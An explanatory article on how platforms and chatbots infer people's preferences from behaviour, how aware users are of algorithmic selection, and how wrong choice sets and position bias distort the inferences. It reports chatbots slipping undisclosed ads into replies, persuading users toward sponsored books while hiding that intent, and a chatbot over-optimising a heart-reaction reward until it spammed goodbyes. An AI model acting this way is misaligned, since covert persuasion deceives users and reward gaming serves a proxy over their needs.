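# Learning preferences from people who don't know an AI is shaping their choices

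## What an AI system infers from behaviour, and what people may not know

Preference learning means estimating what a person wants from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. Social media feeds, online shops, music services and chatbots do this mostly by recording what people do, and occasionally by asking them. Often the same software also selects the options people choose from, and many people don't know this.

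Suppose a woman opens Instagram, assuming that it lists whatever the few hundred people she follows have posted. She looks at a former colleague's holiday photos for eight seconds, flicks past two other posts and stops before reaching one that an old friend posted that morning. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, explains how the app orders posts. The software gathers posts from the accounts a person follows, selects roughly 700, computes a relevance score for about 500 and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It bases these predictions on signals that include likes, comments, reshares and time spent on a post. Her eight seconds therefore count as slight evidence that she enjoys posts like her colleague's, although she probably thinks she only looked at what was there.

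Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users for *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*. More than half believed that the feed showed every story from their friends. They attributed missing stories to scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely, and participants often thought that friends had decided to leave them out. The study is small and old, but it shows how people can mistake an algorithm's ranking decision for evidence about a friendship.

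### Revealed and stated preferences

In economics, a revealed preference is one inferred from a person's choice of one available option over another. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, when economists had theories of utility but no good way to measure it. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked. Feeds rely mainly on revealed preferences, which can differ a good deal from what people say they want.

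Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured both kinds of preference in young American social media users. Participants had one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and were told to react as instinctively as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who showed none, leaving a sample of 20. The coins also don't establish what people really value, since someone filling in a researcher's survey may well favour the respectable post. Because of this concern, the team had its interviewees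 design a feed for an invented person instead of themselves.

People can keep choosing things they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The paper's mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective one. Each item in the feed has probability p of catching the impulsive self, and if it does, the user goes on to the next item without deciding anything. The reflective self can consider leaving only when an item fails to catch the impulsive one. Someone who has had enough will therefore go through p/(1 − p) further items on average, which is one item if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9.

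In the log, those nine items look the same as items the user was interested in. In the model, longer sessions would mean happier users if users had no impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, so the result doesn't require a greedy platform. The result assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the real ones, which is a philosophical choice that the model doesn't establish.

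A learner (the system or company that does the inferring) can be very good at predicting behaviour and still know little about what someone values. The party host, for example, could predict the next handful of chips almost perfectly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a similar gap, which the company measured with a one-question survey in the video feed asking how well a video matched the viewer's interests. When Meta's older rules marked a video as a true interest, users agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised that to 63.2%, so it was still wrong about more than a third of the videos it flagged. The survey answers are also limited, because people rate only videos that the ranking has already shown them, and a video can match someone's interests without making them glad they spent the evening watching.

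Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, use the term "considered preferences" for the choices people would make with adequate information, richer options and enough self-control. Value inference, or drawing conclusions about what a person cares about on reflection, has a similar aim. A record of clicks doesn't contain this information, so a system that infers it from behaviour needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want.

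### The noisy-choice model

The usual assumption is that people tend to choose what is better by their own lights, that they make mistakes, and that they make fewer when more is at stake. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, or the noisy-choice model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to read many kinds of behaviour as choices of this sort, down to a person switching off a robot. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use the same model. Where people choose directly among the things they care about, it comes down to this:

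P(c | θ, C) = exp(β·r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β·r_θ(c′)), with the sum over every c′ in C

The left side is the probability that a person picks option c. The choice set C contains the options the person could have chosen and actually considered. The person's preferences, θ (theta), are written as numbers, such as how much weight they give to humour or length. The reward r_θ(c) is how good option c is for someone with those preferences. The exponential function exp turns every reward into a positive number and stretches the differences, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. They choose at random when β is zero and almost always choose the best option when β is large.

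Suppose a feed offers two videos, a cooking lesson and a clip of politicians shouting at each other, and the learner considers only two hypotheses about the viewer. Under θ₁ the viewer likes quarrels, so the clip has a reward of 1 and the lesson 0. Under θ₂ the viewer likes cooking, and the rewards are reversed. With β at 1, a viewer who likes quarrels picks the clip with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and one who likes cooking picks it with probability about 0.27. Before any choice, the learner assigns each hypothesis a probability of one half.

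Now the viewer taps the clip. Bayes' rule takes the earlier probability of each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the tap under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(θ₁ | clip) = (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73

Researchers use the learner's "belief" to mean only this updated probability. It rises to 0.88 if the viewer makes the same choice from a second pair of this kind, and to 0.95 if the viewer does so a third time.

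The learner's conclusions depend heavily on β, which it usually has to assume. With β at 3, a single tap raises the probability to 0.95, which took three taps before. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that common practice amounts to setting β to 1. Choices alone can't reveal the right value, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities the same. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is especially harmful. In the example, it would lead the learner to mistake a stray tap for a settled taste.

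Also, only the difference between the two rewards affects which option a viewer taps. Subtracting 10 from both rewards changes nothing, so the system can't tell from the taps whether a viewer had two good options or would rather have had neither.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that the noisy-choice model approximates many known systematic biases when the learner estimates β from data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the model is useful but argues that noise can't account for all the ways in which people fail to act optimally. This objection seems stronger when people don't know that an AI picked their options. Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but if people keep erring in the same direction, more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

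*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes this model as the standard one for learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. It proposes letting β vary with how reliable each comparison is likely to be. Feeds rely on the assumption less explicitly. According to Lazar and colleagues, feed ranking systems usually predict several kinds of engagement, together with survey answers and policy scores, and combine them in a weighted sum.

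The formula has no term for what the person knows about the situation. The learner therefore makes the same calculation whether the woman on the bus believes her feed is complete or knows it isn't.

### Three things a person may not know

"Not knowing that an AI is involved" can mean several things, and they don't have to occur together.

The Facebook users who expected every story to appear didn't know that an algorithm chose or ordered what they saw. They may still have known that Facebook kept track of their likes.

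People who type a question into ChatGPT know that software produces the answer, but they may not realise that the question also becomes data about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied chat histories donated by 80 users. They found 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory, a store of notes about the user that carries over into later conversations. For 96% of the entries, they detected no request to remember anything. One participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and the entry read "User likes Nirvana." This is a revealed-preference inference, and a shaky one, since the person might have been looking for a present. Most entries kept closer to what users had written. The 96% figure also shows only who started the saving, not whether users knew about it. Some may have known, since OpenAI's documentation mentions automatic saving and people can review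 and delete the entries.

Someone could know all this and still not know that the system is changing what they want or believe. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) discusses chatbots that work personalised advertising into their replies without disclosing it. Many of the study's participants said that the AI had influenced them and affected their decisions. A user may know that the chatbot keeps notes and still mistake a product suggestion for neutral advice. Self-reports can't settle whether such an advertisement changes a lasting want or just one purchase.

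These gaps in knowledge affect different parts of the formula. Selection affects C because the learner may count options that the person never considered, as when Freedman and colleagues' shopper buys the expensive peanuts without noticing the cheap ones. Knowing that a system is learning from them can change a person's choice, c. They may tap a video partly to get more like it, or avoid one for fear of what will follow. Influence changes θ, which the formula treats as fixed while the learner is still estimating it.

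An AI system can infer the wrong preferences even when people know it learns from their behaviour. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study generally believed that feeds respond to engagement. One of them had liked a single conspiracy post and then got many similar posts, none of which they wanted.

### Where this learning happens in 2026

Social media users can now see slightly more of what their feeds learn about them. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes a screen that lists the topics Meta's AI has inferred from a user's recent activity and lets the user remove some or add others. Lazar and colleagues note that Spotify and YouTube adjust their rankings for aims such as fairness to producers, so a listener who plays the first song on the list is responding to an order based on more than guesses about taste.

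When people shop online, a company they have never dealt with may be learning their preferences. Other firms use tracking scripts to see which products people browse and infer their interests. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) found such scripts on chatbot sites too. Of the 42 platforms they audited, 21 leaked conversation titles to outside trackers and nine leaked users' prompts word for word.

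Chatbot companies also learn from their own users. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last revised in March 2026, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations, unless they opt out. Those who opt out can still rate a reply with a thumbs up or down, according to OpenAI's help page of the same name.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. From a million examples, the team built a model that predicts the chance of a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. The team then trained the chatbot to score well on that prediction. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28%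 more of them in a live test, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When this training went too far, the chatbot began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The model predicted hearts very well, but people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, and they probably did not want more goodbyes.

All these cases raise the questions of whether the inference is accurate and whether it is permissible for anyone to draw it without the person knowing. The woman on the bus may care about her former colleague's holidays, or she may just have looked at the top of the list. The two questions need separate answers, because the note about Nirvana may be true of someone who never agreed to it, and a person who agrees to everything can still end up with a false profile.

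## How many people know that an algorithm selects what they see

Algorithm awareness means knowing that an algorithm selects or orders what one sees, and having some idea of how it does so. In studies from 2014 and 2015, the share of Facebook users who didn't know that the site filtered their feed ranged from about a quarter to more than three quarters. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in the questions the researchers asked, and surveys from 2025 and 2026 have the same problem.

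### The 2015 Facebook study

Eslami and colleagues tested awareness indirectly. They asked 40 people to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a public story, then asked whether it would appear in their feeds. Twenty-five (62.5%) expected it to appear, and the other 15 knew that something filtered the feed. The researchers also asked whether participants had missed stories they would have liked to see, and why. Participants often blamed their friends when posts were missing.

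The team had written a program, FeedVis, that showed people what Facebook had left out of their feeds. One column listed every story a participant's friends had posted over up to a week. A shorter column beside it listed the stories that had reached the feed. Another screen sorted friends by how many of their stories had appeared there.

Fifteen of the people who hadn't known about the filter were very surprised by the length of the full list. Seven had assumed certain friends never posted, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or even angry, including some who had known about the filter. One of them found a post from a friend who needed support and said they would have replied if they had seen it.

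Much of the anger passed, and more than half of the participants came to appreciate the filter, often because the hidden stories were things like birthday wishes between other people. When the team let participants redo Facebook's sorting, they moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the stories. Facebook's software may have been better at judging posts than at judging which friends mattered, but the comparison is rough because participants sorted friends into three categories and stories into only two, which left more room for disagreement about friends.

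Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered an email. Twenty-one said they had started trying to influence their feeds. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and one felt "less snubbed" when a post got few replies. Six were less satisfied, and one had stopped using Facebook.

These people had spent one to three hours in a laboratory, much of it looking at posts hidden from their own feeds, so someone who only reads a notice may react quite differently. The study had no control group, and the follow-up relied on what people said they did. The 62.5% is also a weak estimate for Facebook users in general. The team recruited in and around Champaign, Illinois, and 21 of the 40 participants worked or studied at the University of Illinois. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

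The study is more useful for understanding how people find out. Every participant who opened Facebook more than 20 times a day knew that it filtered their feed. So did all seven who managed a page or group, where Facebook reports how many people each post reached. None of the six who had never adjusted their feed settings knew. Years of membership made no noticeable difference. Most of those who knew had worked it out by comparing how much they saw of different friends. One had about 900 friends but seemed to see posts from only 30 of them.

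### Why the estimates differ

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had reported even lower awareness. Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues (2014) wrote in *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness* that their ongoing survey work suggested fewer than 25% of regular Facebook users knew about the filter. They also described a prize-winning professor of medicine who learned of it at a party and asked, "Why in the world would they do that?"

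A 2015 survey by Rader and Gray seems to contradict both results. According to IntoTheMinds' *Facebook : how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm*, 73% of their respondents felt that some stories were hidden. But Rader and Gray asked whether the feed showed every post by a person's friends, and that wording could lead people to suspect that it didn't. People can also notice that stories are missing without knowing that software hid them. Only about 20% speculated that an algorithm might be responsible, which is close to the 2014 figure. The 20% figure probably understates awareness, since people who answer in their own words don't write down everything they know.

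People who know that a filter exists may still not know what information it uses or what it is for. When one participant in Eslami and colleagues' study learned about Facebook's filter, they wondered whether Facebook was choosing what it thought best for them, and "Based on what?" Someone may know that Instagram ranks posts without knowing that the time they spend on each one affects the ranking. Even if they know that, they may assume that the ranking puts the most important news first.

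People often fill these gaps with theories. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, a 2016 study by Eslami and colleagues based on interviews with 40 Facebook users, identified ten such theories and found that people made plans based on them. These theories can easily be wrong. The study cites earlier research on users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures, when the pictures appeared so often because they were popular with other users. A learner that took the block to mean the user disliked the mother would also be wrong.

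In 2018, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked American adults on Facebook whether they understood why their feed included some posts and not others. *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* reports that 53% did not. This question is harder than whether a filter exists, and people who knew about the filter could still have answered that they didn't understand its choices. Eslami and colleagues mention that Facebook's ranking already used close to 100,000 factors at the time of their study.

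*Kjennskap til algoritmer* ("Knowledge of algorithms"; Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2021) reports surveys of 1,558 people in Norway in 2016 and 1,624 in 2018, weighted to match the population. The surveys asked how aware people were that algorithms present recommendations, advertisements and content online, and gave examples such as Spotify and YouTube. The share reporting no awareness fell from 58.2% to 40.6%, while the share reporting low awareness rose from 12.8% to 20.8%. In 2018, about 61% still reported low awareness or none.

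Gran and colleagues point out that some people may know from experience how these services behave without knowing the word "algorithm", and that others may claim to know more than they do. They assume that this exaggeration stays roughly constant over time. If so, the fall between the two surveys is more reliable than the figure from either one. They suspect that news coverage of the EU's new data protection law and of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which involved Facebook users' data, helped raise awareness, but they can't test this with their survey.

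A longer questionnaire can separate some of these kinds of knowledge. Zarouali and colleagues published the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness scale in 2021. It has 13 items, which people answer on a five-point scale. Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş, in *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness*, adapted it for Turkey and tested it on undergraduates. The items cover four topics:

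- whether algorithms filter media content
- whether they make decisions automatically
- how users and algorithms affect each other
- ethical concerns

The items on users and algorithms come closest to measuring whether people know that a system learns from them. A person could do well on the filtering items and badly on these, and a single question about algorithms would not show the difference. However, any item that mentions an algorithm reveals that one exists, a weakness of the scale that the Sarah question avoided.

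### Who knows less, and what the newest surveys add

Awareness of algorithms differs greatly by age. In Norway in 2018, 59.7% of people aged 50 or over reported no awareness of algorithms, compared with 26.8% of those aged 15 to 29. Among people aged 30 to 49, the share had fallen from 48.3% to 25.7% in two years, bringing them level with the youngest group. Pew found a similar pattern in the United States, where 59% of Facebook users under 30 said they had a good understanding of why posts appeared, compared with 38% of those aged 50 or over. Eder and Sehl's *Being aware of algorithmic personalization* also found differences by age, gender and political interest among 3,030 people in Germany, France and the United Kingdom in 2021.

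In 2018, 46.2% of Norwegians without higher education reported no awareness of algorithms, compared with 23.9% of those with a long university education. Women reported less awareness than men, and the gap had grown since 2016. Gran and colleagues couldn't tell whether the men knew more or were just more inclined to say they did.

*To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (Grant, 2021) summarises an earlier analysis by the Norwegian team. When asked about recommendations, people with low awareness of algorithms tended to be neutral or to answer "I don't know", while those with more awareness had clearer likes and dislikes. A company that surveyed its users about personalisation might therefore mistake a lack of awareness for satisfaction.

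*When knowing more means doing less* (2025) found that among American adults aged 18 to 25, frequent social media use and conservative politics were both associated with lower awareness and knowledge of algorithms. Participants generally said they had been taught little about social media algorithms in secondary school. In the 2015 Facebook study, by contrast, the heaviest users were the ones who knew about the algorithm. One possible reason for the difference is that all 15 people who knew in 2015 also posted stories and could see how others responded, whereas heavy use today may be mostly watching.

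The consumer group Euroconsumers surveyed 3,351 people in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain in 2025. According to a summary by the Lisbon Council, 42% reported not noticing that algorithms were shaping their feeds, which is close to the Norwegian figure from 2018. Some of these people may never have heard of the algorithm, but others may know about it and forget it while they scroll.

In a nationally representative survey in Cybersmile's *Forced Feed 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents did not understand algorithms and 69% wanted more insight into how the algorithm decides what they see. People who want that insight presumably know that an algorithm is involved, so the survey seems to measure confusion about how algorithms work more than ignorance that they are there. Neither survey used anything like the Sarah question, so they can't show how many people still think their feed is complete.

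### What chatbot users know about their data

Many chatbot users don't know that the company may learn from their conversations. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 people in the United Kingdom who used a chatbot at least once a week. Most did not know that companies could use their data to train AI models, or that they could opt out. The researchers found these users by screening 3,270 adults who were representative of the population by age, gender and ethnicity, so the finding is much firmer than one based on 40 Facebook users. They ran the survey in June and July 2024, so the finding is more than two years old.

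*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six AI developers and found that all six train on users' chats. Some of the policies use vague words such as "may". Until September 2025, Anthropic promised in its policy to train on conversations only if users had explicitly opted in. Someone who read that policy carefully in 2024 and hasn't checked it since could now be mistaken about how their chats are used.

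Ratings are even harder to understand from the user's side. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) examined AI features in a range of products. Most gave no indication of what would happen to a user's feedback, such as whether it would help train the model for everyone or only adjust that person's own recommendations. The products also didn't explain who would see the feedback or whether the whole chat would be sent with it. Some sent it immediately, without asking the user to confirm.

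This matters for preference learning because the two uses call for different answers. Someone who gets a correct but dull recipe might give it a thumbs down to see fewer like it, but wouldn't want the model to learn that the recipe was wrong. They can't make that distinction if they don't know how the rating will be used. People may also distrust what a product tells them. When the researchers added a switch for withholding the user's ID, some participants expected the product to send their data with the feedback anyway.

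### Whether people notice advertising inside answers

Advertising is a good test of whether people notice influence, because researchers know exactly what the chatbot was promoting. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that mentioned products in its replies. It identified the topic of the conversation, picked one of ten suitable products at random and instructed a language model to mention it. It also personalised the pitch using a profile of the user built from the chat. The 179 participants used this chatbot, a version with a "sponsored" notice or one without advertisements.

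Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of the people who got advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that they were looking at advertising. One participant "felt like it was just giving suggestions." About half of those whose chatbot carried the notice didn't see it. With the stronger of the two language models, people rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements. Each group had only about 30 people, so small differences in the ratings mean little. This chatbot advertised in every reply where the product was remotely relevant, so commercial advertising could easily be harder to spot.

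A much larger experiment measured what people chose as well as what they noticed. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to pick a book that they might actually receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models. In one group, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In three others, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose them.

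Afterwards, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
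| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to conceal its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

With the persuading chatbot, 61.2% of participants picked a sponsored book, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so participants' existing tastes can't explain the difference. A learner that treated every choice as a revealed preference would count the chatbot's influence as part of the reader's taste.

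Most people who used the unlabelled persuading chatbot failed to identify the books it favoured because they didn't suspect it of favouring any. Only 22.3% thought it had favoured anything, and they identified the right books with 80.1% accuracy. Multiplying the two figures gives the score of 17.9%.

Two of the other scores are harder to interpret. On the search page, the placement barely affected what people chose, so they had little to notice. The participants with labels had read a warning and seen the word "Sponsored" next to the books, yet they scored only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people didn't consider the labels when judging whether the chatbot was biased. If so, some of these participants knew about the promotion but didn't call it bias.

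The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them choose again between keeping their book and taking a dollar instead. Across the whole experiment, between 30% and 39% had first chosen to keep the book. In the groups with a persuading chatbot, the share fell by about five percentage points after the disclosure, and most people who had chosen to keep their book did so again.

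Software may be better than people at spotting this kind of advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that trained programs can identify inserted advertisements with high precision. But that evidence covers only advertising text placed in an answer. A chatbot can also favour a sponsor by how it frames a question or which options it leaves out, and then there may be no brand name to notice.

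### Which kinds of unawareness are still common

Fewer people are probably unaware now that an algorithm selects what they see. The Norwegian researchers asked the same question twice and found that the share who didn't know fell by almost 18 points in two years. The newer surveys aren't enough to confirm that the trend continued, but much of what they measure is confusion about how the algorithm works. Older people and those with less education are still the most likely not to know.

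Whether people know that a system learns from them depends on the product. According to Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat*, 88% of people who use social media every day consider how their own behaviour changes what appears in their feeds. In 2024, most regular chatbot users in the United Kingdom didn't know that companies could use their data for training.

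Not noticing influence seems to be the most common of the three, at least with chatbots. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers set out to influence people, so it can't show how often ordinary chatbots influence them. In the book experiment, more than three quarters of the people who used the unlabelled persuading chatbot noticed no favouritism, even though they could see they were talking to a chatbot.

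## When the options were selected without the chooser's knowledge

To learn from a choice, a learner has to know what the person was choosing between. The noisy-choice model compares the option a person picked with the other options in the choice set. If the learner assumes the wrong set, it will draw the wrong conclusion even when the person chose carefully.

Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a dull, cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer a liking for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts, when the shopper may just have wanted peanuts.

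Shoppers overlook things by accident, but people using a feed never see most of the options because software has already removed them, and many don't know this.

### How one pick can mislead

Suppose a viewer sees two videos, A and C, and picks A. The platform also has a video B, which it didn't show. The learner has two hypotheses about how much the viewer would enjoy each video:

| | A | B | C |
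|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Under hypothesis 2, the viewer likes B much more than any other option. The learner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half, and β is 1.

If the learner uses the true choice set, the probability of picking A is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, under both hypotheses, so the pick leaves the hypotheses at 50/50. This is correct, since nobody can find out whether a viewer likes B by watching them choose between A and C.

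Now suppose the learner assumes that B was available too. Under hypothesis 1, the viewer picks A with probability e²/(e² + 1 + 1), about 0.79. Under hypothesis 2, the viewer would usually pick B, and the probability of picking A is only e²/(e² + e⁴ + 1), about 0.12. Bayes' rule then gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.79/(0.79 + 0.12), or 87%. If the viewer picks A over C again, this rises to 98%, and the learner is almost certain that the viewer dislikes B, a video they have never seen.

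Learners make assumptions like this with real data. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) used sales records from an online wine retailer and assumed that a customer who had bought one category of wine and not another preferred the first. A customer who had never come across Portuguese reds would therefore count as having rejected them. They recognised this problem and gave more weight to comparisons between wines that customers were less likely to encounter. But they estimated those chances from purchase records and product attributes, without a log of what each customer had seen. Their method recommended wines better than a list of bestsellers did, but that doesn't establish that it separated taste from exposure.

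### Which errors do the most harm

Freedman and colleagues sorted choice-set errors into five classes. In the A classes, the person could have chosen the option that was best for them, while in the B classes that option appears only in the set the learner assumed. The number describes the assumed set: 1 if it leaves out real options, 2 if it includes extra ones, and 3 if it does both. There is no B1 because an assumed set with no extra options can't contain a better option than the person had.

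| Class | Error in the assumed set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Extra options | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The regret figures come from simulations in which a robot had to cross a 20-by-20 grid, with lava in some squares, to reach a goal in the opposite corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their choice set. The robot used this to estimate how much the person minded lava and long journeys, then planned its own route. Regret is how much worse the robot did, judged by the person's true preferences, than it would have done with the correct choice set. A negative figure means the robot did better with the wrong choice set than with the correct one.

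The median regret was zero in every class, so the robot often did no worse with the wrong set. The average for B3 was high because a few of the 24 runs had very high regret, up to 24.7.

In the example with the videos, the class of the error depends on which hypothesis is true. If hypothesis 1 is true, A was the best video anyway, and the learner's error (A2) pushes it towards the truth by luck. If hypothesis 2 is true, the same error is a B2 error, and the learner is 87% sure of something false. The learner can't use the picks to tell which case it is in. The class also doesn't determine whether the learner will be too confident. The viewer's picks made the learner overconfident, whereas A2 and B2 errors tended to make the robot underconfident.

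#### When errors cancel

A1 and A2 have exactly opposite averages, and a proof by Freedman and colleagues explains why. Suppose a person would pick the same option from either of two choice sets. Suppose also that the learner does worse by some amount if it assumes the second set when the person has the first. If the sets are swapped, the pick stays the same, so the learner's two possible conclusions do too, but the right one is now the wrong one. The learner therefore gains exactly what it lost before. If both situations are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

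This result probably doesn't help much with a feed. It requires the person to make the same pick from either set, but a viewer who loves B would not have picked A if B had been there. It also requires errors in both directions to be equally common. People do have options that a platform leaves out, such as reading a book, but there is no reason to expect these to balance the thousands of videos they never saw.

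#### A realistic bias

Freedman and colleagues drew the choice sets at random in most of their experiments, which they admit is unrealistic. In a fifth grid, they also tested one plausible human habit. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it also considered a route that avoided the lava altogether but never reached the goal.

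The person didn't consider the safe route and demonstrated a long one through some lava. The robot assumed that they had rejected it and drew badly wrong conclusions about their preferences. The regret was 0.666, about three times the average for B2, although the two choice sets differed by a single route.

#### How a learner can come to believe the opposite

In class B3, the person's pick can be the worst option in the learner's assumed set. One simulated person had to choose between two terrible routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that the options were that route and several shorter ones with less lava, and its set left out the worse route the person had rejected. It inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys.

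Something similar could happen with videos. Suppose a viewer who hates violence has to choose between a mildly violent film and a brutal one, and picks the mild one. Suppose also that the films have violence scores of 1 and 3, and that a film's value to a viewer is plus its score if they like violence and minus its score if they dislike it. If the learner knows the correct choice set, uses a β of 1 and starts with even odds, it infers from this pick an 88% chance that the viewer dislikes violence. But if it thinks the alternative was a film with no violence, it infers a 73% chance that the viewer likes violence. Three such picks raise this to 95%.

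The other classes can't go wrong in quite this way. In B2, the assumed set still includes whatever the person turned down, so the learner can compare the pick with at least one worse option. In the A classes, the person can choose the best option. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. That makes B3 less likely, but it wouldn't help the viewer who never saw B.

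### What a platform's records can correct

A learner with good records can avoid many of the errors above because it doesn't have to guess which options were displayed. If a platform's log shows that the viewer had A and C on the screen, the platform can put A and C into the formula and get 50/50. The calculation is the same whether the viewer believes these are the only two videos in the world or knows that an algorithm picked them from millions. So the viewer's ignorance of the selection doesn't by itself make the evidence unreliable.

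The log isn't quite enough, though, because people don't look at everything on a screen. They look at the top of a list more than the bottom, and so they click on the top more, even when the items there are no better. This is called position bias. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, describe the standard way to model it:

P(click) = P(the person looks at that position) × P(the person finds the item attractive)

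Suppose that each of two posts would appeal to half of a platform's users. The platform shows both posts to 1,000 people, one at the top, where everyone looks, and the other in tenth place, where 10% look. The top post gets about 500 clicks and the other about 50. Someone who treated clicks as preferences would conclude that the top post is ten times as popular.

#### Inverse-propensity weighting

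The usual correction is to divide each click by the probability that the person looked at that position. Each click on the top post then counts once and each click on the tenth counts ten times, which gives both posts a weighted total of 500. Researchers call this probability the propensity and the method inverse-propensity weighting. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) proved that the method gives the right answer on average if the propensities are correct and every relevant item has some chance of being seen.

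They tested the method on simulated clicks. A ranking program that ignored position bias stopped improving despite more data, because every new click had the same bias. The corrected program kept improving and approached the performance of one trained on complete human ratings. But with little data, the uncorrected program did better, because the correction can count one stray click at the bottom of a list as ten.

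To use the method, a platform has to find out how often people look at each position. Joachims and colleagues did this on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with a randomly chosen one from the first 21 places and compared how often people clicked on the same result in its old and new positions. They estimated that people looked at the least-noticed positions about 12% as often as the top one. The ranking they trained using these estimates did significantly better with the site's users than the hand-made ranking the site had been using.

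Without such swaps, the clicks may not be enough to separate position from taste. If a post always appears in fifth place and 10% of people click on it, perhaps 20% looked and half of those liked it, or perhaps half looked and only 20% of those liked it. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show that a platform can separate the two if the same items, or items with similar features, appear in different positions. They also show that when a model of how people click is wrong, a less random ranking can make its errors worse. Companies may find it hard to run the necessary experiments. According to *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025), live tests are scarce and teams often plan them months ahead.

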